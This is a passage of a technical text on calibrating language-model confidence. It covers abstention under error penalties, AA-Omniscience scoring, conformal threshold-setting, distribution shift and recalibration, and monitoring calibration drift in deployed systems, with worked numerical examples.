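In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this discourages a useful safeguard. They asked four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then added a rule that the model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table gives the results for two of the models.

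| Model | Accuracy | With safeguard | Score if errors lose 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The pattern was the same for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard every time. But the experiment changes only prompts and scoring, so it can't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from training them to do well on such tests.

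The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target and its matching penalty for errors in the instructions, as described earlier. A single model can then adjust when it abstains and do best under every penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best under some penalties, while one that abstains less does best under others. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such targets to the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely influence which models companies release.

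This works only if models respond to the target, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often as the target rose, but without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with stated penalties from 1 to 100 and found that they almost never declined. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

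Moon separated the effect of the target from that of the wording, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a target of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

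Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better, but a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is applying the target. Evaluators can check whether it ever declines a question at a low target but answers the same question at a higher one. Without the line limiting the form of the reply, one model failed this check on about 40% of the questions.

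The results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because confidence can influence which questions a model declines while the prompt's wording largely determines how many it declines.

### AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks already penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100.

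On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions too easy for current models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered about 9%. Its selective risk is therefore roughly 13%.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, with 8%. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate on the original questions, 28%. A low rate alone is weak evidence of usefulness, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.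 Such a model's net score is also zero, which reflects its usefulness better.

A model can score worse on the hallucination rate because it answers more questions correctly. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking gives 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong and declines 9%, and an update lets it correctly answer one more question in every hundred instead of declining. Accuracy and the net score each rise by 1 point, but the non-hallucination rate falls from 9/21 to 8/20, or by 2.9 points. If the ranking simply adds the weighted percentages, the model loses 0.04 points overall.

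### Setting the threshold on labelled data

An operator can use labelled answers to similar queries to measure how many errors remain at each confidence threshold, then choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit. This doesn't require trusting the model's decision or taking its confidence scores at face value. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that holds for any score, calibrated or not, although an uninformative score leads to more abstention.

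In its basic form, the method limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, including the ones the system declines. Let k(τ) be the number of wrong answers that the system would give to n labelled queries at threshold τ. For a limit α, the operator picks the lowest threshold at which

(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and keeps it at least that strict from then on. The chance that the system answers the next query wrongly is then at most α. With 1,000 labelled queries and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 errors.

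The guarantee requires the new query to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 queries is equally likely. Suppose someone knew all n + 1 outcomes and chose the lowest threshold with at most α(n + 1) errors. Each query is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of an error on it would be at most α. The operator doesn't know the new outcome, so they add 1 to the error count in case it is an error. This can raise the threshold but not lower it, and a higher threshold can't add errors, so the chance of an error is still at most α.

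A system can keep errors below a set share of all queries and still have a high error rate among the answers users see. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also distinguish these two rates in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* The table assumes 1,000 queries and an error limit of 5% of them.

| Coverage | Wrong answers allowed | Selective risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% |
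| 50% | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 50 | 50% |

Limiting selective risk directly requires a different calculation, which Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) also call conformal risk control in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For a given threshold, they count the errors among the labelled queries that the system would answer and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ (here a chosen failure rate, unrelated to the δ in the theorem above). The threshold passes if the bound is below α.

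With a 5% limit on selective risk and a 5% failure rate for the test, a threshold passes if 59 answers contain no errors. With 300 answers, at most 8 can be wrong, a measured error rate of only 2.7%. If a threshold chosen in advance has a true selective risk above 5%, it will pass in at most 5% of labelled samples. This guarantee does not cover every subgroup or any particular answer.

Choosing the threshold from the same data weakens this guarantee. Salem and colleagues test 100 candidate thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes, which makes a bad threshold more likely to pass by chance. Their correction accounts for the number of groups but not the number of thresholds. Zong and colleagues describe two rules that address this, one of which divides the allowed failure rate among the thresholds tested.

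An acceptable average error rate can also hide a group with too many errors. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of questions, a single threshold let a group exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty eliminated the observed violations for two models on ARC Challenge, a science exam, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. One of those models, Qwen3-4B, declined every question on the harder MMLU-Pro.

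A more informative score can reduce this loss of coverage. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, then compared it with Qwen's own recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA. At two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and overall selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. These thresholds relied on estimated probabilities and carried no conformal guarantee. (Whether a threshold set on one dataset works on another is a separate question.)

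### Calibration among the answers that remain

Once a system declines some queries, users see confidence scores only for the answers that remain. Selective calibration means that the scores match accuracy among those answers:

P(correct | score = p, answered) = p, for every p that occurs among them.

If a perfectly calibrated system decides by the score alone, this follows because the system treats all answers with the same score alike. It may not follow if the decision depends on another signal, such as a separate error detector, a topic filter or the model's own choice to decline.

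In the earlier example, two equally large groups share a score of 0.80, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Overall ECE is zero. If an error detector removes the weaker group, selective risk falls from 20% to 5%, but ECE among the remaining answers rises to 0.15 because their score is too low. If the operator instead sends the easier group to a database, the remaining answers still show 80% confidence but are right only 65% of the time. ECE is again 0.15, but now users will trust the answers too much.

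In the I-CALM results, ECE was sometimes higher and sometimes lower over the questions a model chose to answer than over all questions. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.104 over all questions, counting its forced guesses, and 0.147 over those it chose to answer. The same restriction raised ECE from 0.446 to 0.497 for Llama 3 8B and lowered it from 0.332 to 0.308 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

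ECE can also be higher among the answered questions when a confidence threshold, rather than the model's own choice, determines which questions are answered. When Zong and colleagues applied a threshold to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, ECE was 0.202 among the answered questions, compared with 0.172 overall. A threshold doesn't change the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, but it removes the less confident answers. If those answers had smaller gaps, removing them raises the average.

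An operator who shows confidence scores to users should measure ECE on the answers that pass the filter and, if necessary, recalibrate on a labelled sample of those answers. Changing the filter can change how accurate these answers are at each score, so the operator needs to repeat the check after each change, even if the language model stays the same.

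## Queries outside the training distribution

Recalibration and threshold-setting both depend on labelled answers to queries like those the system will receive. Users eventually ask other kinds of questions, and a system that was perfectly calibrated on the labelled data may assign 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time. Distribution shift is a difference between the queries a model receives in use and those it was trained or calibrated on.

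For a language model, "training distribution" can mean any of three bodies of data:

- **Pretraining text** largely determines which facts a model can recall. A question about an event after the text was collected is outside it, and so in practice is a question about someone the text barely mentions.
- **Confidence-training data** are the questions that developers use to train a model, or a classifier attached to it, to estimate whether its answers are right.
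- **Labelled calibration data** are the graded answers that an operator uses to recalibrate scores or choose a threshold.

A question about a famous novelist is well covered by the pretraining text, but it is outside the confidence-training data if the developers trained confidence only on mathematics, and outside the calibration data if the operator graded only answers about tax. Most experiments on distribution shift vary the confidence-training data or the calibration data because researchers control those, while developers rarely publish their pretraining text.

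Unfamiliar queries also differ from unanswerable ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which more relevant data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that no data will remove. A question about the next number on a roulette wheel is familiar but unanswerable. A system that gives any guess a confidence of 1/37 is calibrated on such questions and will decline them at any sensible threshold. A question about the largest employer in a small town in 1911 may be unfamiliar, even though an archive holds the answer. The two distinctions match only loosely, since a question with a false premise is unanswerable without involving chance. An operator can grade a batch of roulette questions and use the results to fix the confidence scores, but lacks such graded examples for unfamiliar queries.

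### A change in the mix

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.90. It is right 92% of the time on familiar queries and 52% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a share u of the queries is unfamiliar, accuracy at that score is

0.92 − 0.40u.

The last column of the table uses the earlier penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at exactly 0.90.

| Unfamiliar queries | Accuracy at a score of 0.90 | Accuracy minus confidence | Total payoff |
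|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | +0.02 | 200 |
| 5% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 84% | −0.06 | −600 |
| 40% | 76% | −0.14 | −1,400 |
| 100% | 52% | −0.38 | −3,800 |

When 5% of the evaluator's test queries are unfamiliar, the system looks perfectly calibrated at a confidence score of 90%. It answers 24 of the 50 unfamiliar queries wrong, but the calibration measure pools these errors with the 76 wrong answers to familiar queries. The grouping loss at this score is only 0.0076. If the unfamiliar share rises to 40%, the system is overconfident by 14 percentage points, although it is no less accurate on either kind of query.

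### The calibration ceiling

A recalibration map fitted on old queries can't repair this. Let old(s) and new(s) be the accuracy at score s among old and new queries. With unlimited old data, the best map replaces s with old(s), and the gap on the new queries is

| old(s) − new(s) |.

Extra old data brings the map closer to old(s), which does nothing about the difference between old(s) and new(s). In the example that difference is 0.14, whether the operator has graded a thousand old answers or a billion. (This assumes that the map keeps different scores apart. If it merges them, some gaps may cancel.)

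Now suppose the operator knows only that accuracy on the new queries lies somewhere between a and b, and gives all of them the same score c. The largest possible gap is whichever is bigger, c − a or b − c. Moving c in either direction shrinks one and enlarges the other, so the safest choice makes them equal:

c = (a + b) / 2, with an assured gap of (b − a) / 2.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that if a procedure gives intervals that contain the true accuracy with a certain probability, then using the midpoints as scores keeps the gap between score and true accuracy within half the width of the widest interval, with at least that probability.

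With no knowledge at all, a is 0 and b is 1, so the safest score is 0.5 and the assured gap is also 0.5. This limit is the calibration ceiling (not a standard term), the best match between confidence and accuracy that anyone can assure for queries unlike the available labelled data. It limits only what an operator can promise, since the old scores may still fit the new queries well.

Grading a small sample of answers to the new queries greatly reduces the assured gap. If 30 of 50 answers are right, a 95% interval for accuracy on these queries runs from about 0.46 to 0.72, and the assured gap drops from 0.5 to 0.13. If 300 of 500 are right, it drops to about 0.04.

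If every new query gets the same score, the scores can't rank those queries, so AUROC among them is 0.5. The operator could keep the original order by compressing the scores into a narrow band, such as 0.499 to 0.501, which adds at most 0.001 to the assured gap. But the old data don't guarantee that this order is useful for the new queries.

A system can sometimes decide whether to abstain without calibrated confidence. Suppose its accuracy is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.8. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold for answering is 0.9, which is above the whole range, so the system should decline whatever its true accuracy is. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the threshold is 0.5, which falls inside the range, so the operator has to learn more about the accuracy or choose without knowing which option is better.

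### Reweighting the old answers

The operator can do better if the old and new queries overlap. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when some kinds of query become more or less common but the chance of a right answer to any given query stays the same. The operator can then give each old labelled answer the weight

w = how common such a query is now / how common it was in the labelled data,

and use the weighted share of right answers in each bin as that bin's accuracy.

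In the example, unfamiliar queries went from 5% to 40%, so their weight is 8. Familiar queries went from 95% to 60%, so theirs is 0.632. Of the 1,000 old answers, 874 familiar ones and 26 unfamiliar ones were right, and the weighted accuracy is

(874 × 0.632 + 26 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.76.

That is the correct value for the new mix, and it took no new labels.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, used this idea for recalibration. In a simulated example, they fitted an ordinary recalibration map on old data. Among old cases with a score between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive, as good calibration requires, but nearly all new cases in the same band were positive. The map left the classifier worse calibrated on the new data than it was without recalibration. Weighting the old cases by the true ratios brought the classifier close to perfect calibration.

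Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The 50 unfamiliar answers carry 40% of the total weight, so the estimate of 0.76 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, whereas it would be 1.4 with 1,000 graded answers to new queries. Gupta and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights. This square is 1 without a shift and about 160 here.

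Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for a finite sample requires known, bounded weights. In practice an operator has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, which needs no labels. If the estimates converge on the true weights as the data grow, calibration is guaranteed in the limit. If the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily, Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless". If the old data contain no queries of some new kind, there is nothing to reweight, so the ceiling applies to those queries in full.

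### When a shift does no harm

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition under which calibration is preserved under covariate shift. Accuracy at a given score stays the same if and only if the average true chance of being correct, among queries with that score, stays the same. This is close to a restatement, because accuracy at a score is that average, but it usefully corrects the idea that new queries must break calibration. If legal questions replace medical ones at a score of 0.90, and the system gets 90% of each right, it remains calibrated at that score.

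A short calculation with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how large the harm can be. At any score, accuracy changes by at most

(standard deviation of the true chances) × (standard deviation of the weights),

with both measured on the old queries that have that score. In the example this is 0.087 × 1.61 = 0.14, exactly the change that occurred. The 0.087 is the square root of the grouping loss, so a grouping loss too small to worry anyone can turn into a large calibration error when the mix changes a lot. If the grouping loss were zero, no change in the mix could affect accuracy at that score.

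The condition is hard to check because nobody observes the true chances. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra classifier trained on the old labels, then train the main model to bring the old and new averages together. This can work only if the extra classifier is reliable on the new queries, and the old labels are not enough to verify that.

### Confidence far from its training data

Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that recalibrating models on familiar data did not keep them well calibrated once the test data shifted. Kamath, Jia and Liang reported in 2020 that question-answering models were overconfident on questions from unfamiliar datasets. The researchers got better results with a separate error predictor trained on some unfamiliar questions, even when the test questions came from a different source than those used in training.

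Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, then tested them on topics that had not appeared in training. They measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the right option. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

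They then compared accuracy with answer consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for certainty. Suppose a model puts 95% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is 0.82 whichever option it favors, but its accuracy is 0.95 if that option is right and less than 0.02 if it is wrong.

On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than its correlation with consistency. On science and medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, its correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency. Confidence trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on science and medicine.

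Confidence on distant topics can track accuracy as well as consistency. In one medical example, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, since a model that keeps choosing the same option is often right. But many questions on which the model kept choosing the same wrong option also received high confidence, and the predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing. No threshold on such a score will catch those errors. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

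In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models to state their confidence, using 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model gave one confidence score before reasoning and another after answering. The researchers rewarded the early score for matching the share of sampled answers that were right, and the late score for matching whether that particular answer was right. The table shows results for the late score on new mathematics problems and on three other tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

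| Test | 7B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B model: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

ECE was three to five times as high on TriviaQA as on mathematics, but AUROC was no lower, so confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well. An operator with some graded trivia answers could reduce the calibration error by recalibrating. Recalibration would help less with the 7B model on GPQA, where an AUROC of 0.585 means its scores were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, so an unfamiliar subject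 doesn't always make calibration much worse.

SimpleQA is both unfamiliar and much harder, and we can't separate the two effects from the table. The mathematics training carried over to some extent, since the same models had ECEs of 0.789 and 0.942 on SimpleQA when trained with a reward for right answers only. But ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399 are still far too high to take the confidence scores at face value.

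Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two confidence rewards. For the 7B model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028), but a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296) and TriviaQA (0.128 compared with 0.082). A developer choosing between the two versions by ECE on familiar data would have picked the one that did worse on the other two datasets.

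### Recalibration maps on new datasets

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found a similar reversal in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Their method needs no correctness labels. The model answers each calibration question twice, and isotonic regression maps its confidence score to the chance that the two answers agree. They tested the method on nine reasoning models, using either token probabilities or a score learned from the model's internal activations. The table gives average ECE. The "familiar" column covers different tests from the others, so comparing values within a column is safer than comparing them across a row.

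| Score | Familiar queries | New languages | New mathematics test | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

Recalibrated token probabilities were best on familiar queries but never best under a distribution shift. On a new mathematics test they were worse than the raw probabilities, as in Pampari and Ermon's simulation. Recalibration still helped in the other two cases, so a recalibration map fitted to old data is often better than none. However, the operator can't tell whether it helps without labels for the new queries.

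Zollo and colleagues also measured agreement directly, by sampling 100 more answers to each new query. This gave the lowest ECE under every kind of shift, averaging 0.074 compared with 0.110 for the learned score. The measure doesn't depend on old calibration data, which probably explains part of its advantage. It is still vulnerable to mistakes that the model repeats, and few operators could generate 100 extra answers for every query.

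In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used correctness labels to train a small neural network that turns a single raw score into a probability of being right. They trained it on one of three datasets, TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) or PopQA, and tested it on another. Across the six train-test pairs, ECE was on average 13.88 percentage points lower than with the raw scores. It was still about 13 to 26 points, compared with 6 to 14 when the network was trained and tested on the same dataset.

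The paper also reports an average rise of 0.24 in AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.0024 on the usual scale. This figure appears to be a total, because the six changes in the paper's table add up to 0.24 and average 0.04. Either way, ranking was essentially unchanged on average.

Some individual changes were much larger than the average. Moving the map from TriviaQA to SciQ raised AUROC by 5 points, while moving it from SciQ to PopQA lowered it by 6. A strictly increasing map could not have changed AUROC, but this network can reverse the order of the scores. One of the ten raw scores, based on how a model's activations change from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 0.349 on SciQ and 0.651 after mapping, which is what an exact reversal would produce. On PopQA the same raw score had an AUROC of 0.724. Reversing it there would give 0.276, which alone would lower the average over the ten scores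 by about 4.5 points. A strictly increasing map is safer when unfamiliar queries are expected, because it can't make the ranking worse.

### Thresholds on new data

A conformal threshold's guarantee holds only for queries exchangeable with the labelled ones. In the test by Salem and colleagues mentioned earlier, a single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the share of hard questions rose only from a third to a half. They defined "hard" by the same score that the threshold used, which might have exaggerated the problem. With difficulty defined by another model's scores, errors still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials for the three models, compared with 9% to 11% without a shift.

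Changing the prompt alone can invalidate an abstention threshold. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold chosen with a standard prompt gave an error rate of 7.3% on science questions. Asking the model to reason step by step, with the same questions and threshold, raised the error rate to 20.3%. A new threshold, chosen using graded answers to the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. More formal wording made almost no difference.

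A threshold can also fail by making a model abstain too often. Salem and colleagues chose thresholds on MMLU-Pro and applied them to ARC Challenge, which is easier. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% of the questions, and the other two models answered none. Llama answered 70% when they chose its threshold on ARC itself. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro answers raised its coverage only to 38%, whereas using 100 graded ARC answers raised it to 56% and using 500 raised it to 70%. With 25 graded answers, Llama answered nothing, because it takes at least 29 answers, all correct, to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

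### Detecting unfamiliar queries

A separate detector can add information that the confidence score lacks. It is meant to identify unfamiliar queries, using either the query itself or how the model responds to it. When it flags a query, the system can decline to answer, pass the query to a person, or use a different recalibration map.

One approach is to measure the distance from a query to the nearest labelled ones, using numerical representations of their meaning. Another is to compare the predictions of several models. Simeone and Romano describe a measure that subtracts the average entropy of the models' separate predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction, where entropy is how spread out a set of probabilities is. If two models both give two answers 50% each, the difference is zero, as one would expect for a coin toss. If one model is certain of the first answer and the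 other of the second, the averaged prediction is again 50% each, but the difference is one bit, the maximum for two answers. The measure can therefore separate a lack of knowledge from real randomness, but it misses errors that the models share, which are likely when they learned from much the same text.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar queries and 10% of familiar ones, and the system declines to answer the flagged queries. The table shows the effect on the earlier 1,000 answers with a score of 0.90, assuming that flagged and unflagged answers are equally accurate within each group.

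| Unfamiliar queries | Answers kept | Accuracy without detector | With detector | Accuracy of withheld answers | Payoff without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 865 | 90% | 91.5% | 80% | 0 | 133 |
| 40% | 620 | 76% | 86.8% | 58% | −1,400 | −196 |

The detector helps in both cases. When 40% of queries are unfamiliar, however, the system would still do better to decline everything, because the loss from answering the 80 unfamiliar queries the detector misses is greater than the gain from answering the 540 familiar ones. When 5% are unfamiliar, most of the withheld answers are to familiar queries, and four in five of those would have been right.

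An operator can set a detector's false alarm rate using only familiar data, for example by choosing a cut-off that flags 10% of it. The share of unfamiliar queries the detector catches depends on what those queries are, so its catch rate on one kind is a poor guide to its catch rate on another. Detection therefore has a limit similar to the calibration ceiling.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to where confidence fails. Yax and colleagues measured each test question's distance from the 100 nearest training questions. That distance correlated at 0.49 with whether confidence was closer to consistency than to accuracy, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A short question about an obscure person can look much like one about a celebrity, which may be why Srey and colleagues' maps transferred less well to and from PopQA. Conversely, a detector that compared queries with CALIBER's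 mathematics problems would presumably flag all of GPQA, even though the 30B model's confidence remained nearly as reliable there.

Some changes affect whether a model's answers are right without changing the queries. After an election, "Who is the prime minister?" is as familiar as before, but the answer the model learned may now be wrong. Importance weighting also fails here, because the chance of a right answer to the same query has changed. Detecting such a change requires newly graded answers.

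## Monitoring calibration in production

Calibration drift is a change over time in the relation between confidence and accuracy in a deployed system. It can begin when users ask new kinds of questions, when facts change, or when someone updates the model or its prompt. An operator can confirm it only by grading recent answers. The work has five steps:

1. Log every query with its confidence score, answer, model version and type.
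2. Draw a random sample from the log and grade the answers.
3. Compare confidence with accuracy, overall and for each type of query.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap is larger than chance would explain.
5. Find the cause and respond.

### What to log

The log should also record the prompt, the sampling settings, whether the system abstained and, if it did, the answer it withheld.

A model's name does not identify its version, because providers update models without renaming them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who label data with language models, recommends recording the provider, version, date, numerical precision and hardware. Low-precision arithmetic alone can make two seemingly identical runs differ.

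A chatbot's calibration also depends on where in the conversation a question comes. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error rose significantly over five turns for two of the three models tested. If users start having longer conversations, overall calibration could get worse even though the model hasn't changed.

### Which answers to grade

Suppose accuracy in a confidence bin is near 90%, and the operator wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of graded answers needed is

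1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

If about 90% of the answers in a confidence bin are right, estimating that accuracy to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 138 graded answers, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 864. With five bins for each of six types of query, even the 5-point margin takes more than 4,000 graded answers, so most operators will need fewer bins. Operators should also report the margin when they find no change, because accuracy could have fallen from 90% to 85% even if 124 of 138 graded answers are right.

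These figures assume a random sample, but in practice the easiest labels to collect come from complaints, which are far from random. Suppose 1,000 answers have a score of 0.90 and 900 of them are right. Users dispute 40 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones. The table shows the accuracy an operator would find, on average, for each way of choosing which answers to grade.

| Answers graded | Number | Apparent accuracy |
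|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers only | 58 | 31% |
| All disputed answers and a random tenth of the rest | 152 | 70% |
| The same 152, weighted | 152 | 90% |

Each answer's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. A disputed answer was certain to be sampled, so it counts once. Every other answer had a one-in-ten chance, so it counts ten times.

Grading only the queries that the system answered causes a similar bias. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator would learn nothing about accuracy at lower scores. If a model update made the answers scored at 0.8 right 95% of the time, the system would go on declining those queries, and the operator would not see the improvement in the graded sample. Weighting can't correct for this when declined queries have no chance of selection, so the operator has to grade some withheld answers as well. If the sample includes 5% of the answered queries and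 2% of the declined ones, their weights are 20 and 50, respectively.

When the model itself declines to answer, there may be no withheld answer to grade. The operator can then ask the model for a best guess outside the live system, as Zong and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Late labels and grading errors

Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, describe how much the availability of labels varies between applications. An advertising system records almost at once whether someone clicked, while labels for medical images take expert time, may arrive long after the prediction, and can be wrong because experts disagree.

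Late labels cause bias if wrong answers are identified sooner than right ones. A customer may report a wrong answer within a day, while the operator counts an answer as right only after a month without complaints. Measured accuracy for the most recent week will then always be too low. It is safer to compare whole weeks of queries once nearly all their labels have arrived, although this delays every alarm by the time spent waiting for labels.

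Operators who use a language model as a grader get labels quickly but have to watch for changes in the grader. If it rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the true accuracy is

(measured accuracy − b) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose 90% of answers are right and the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 86%. If an update makes the grader reject 10% of right answers, measured accuracy falls to 81.5%, and the system appears to have drifted. The operator can catch this by rerunning the grader on a fixed set of answers that people have graded. But the formula corrects only the average. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that graders' errors may be correlated. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model will pass the wrong answers to which the model assigns the most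 confidence.

A few wrong labels can trigger a calibration alarm. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated medical records from a correct model, then erased the recorded event for the ten highest-risk patients in every 1,000. Ebrahim's test reported miscalibration in 67% of the trials. This result was correct, because the model's predictions were miscalibrated against the recorded data, but rebuilding the model would have been the wrong response because the errors were in the labels.

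### Comparing confidence with accuracy

ECE is a poor metric to monitor by itself because it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and noise inflates it more in weeks with few labels. The signed gap, accuracy minus mean confidence, shows the direction of the error and is less noisy. The operator should also track selective risk, AUROC and coverage. Coverage can be measured without labels, so a change in it is often the earliest sign that something has changed.

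It also helps to separate a change in level from a change in slope. Both appear in the curve that Platt scaling fits, which in log-odds is

log-odds of being right = α + β × log-odds of the score,

where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration means a level α of 0 and a slope β of 1. The table shows what happens to accuracy when the odds of being right halve at every score, and when the slope falls to 0.5.

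| Score | Accuracy if calibrated | Odds halved | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 11% | 33% |

An operator who looked only at answers scored at 0.80 could not tell a drop in the calibration curve's level from a drop in its slope. When the level falls, high-scoring answers are still much more reliable than low-scoring ones, so recalibration restores most of the scores' usefulness. When the slope falls, recalibration can correct the numbers, but the scores carry less information about which answers are right.

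Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applies this distinction to models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will pay off their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the total number of early payoffs rises even if the same kinds of borrower remain the most likely to refinance. Xu therefore tests the slope by taking each month's total as given and looking only at which loans were paid off, because the level doesn't affect which loans make up a given total.

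Xu's results also suggest caution about AUROC, which varied a great deal even in simulated months with the real loans and totals and a fixed slope. For a model retrained every year, the simulations reproduced 78% of the actual variance in monthly AUROC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% from 2016 to 2025 (48% to 100%). A fall in AUROC from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence that the scores have become less informative.

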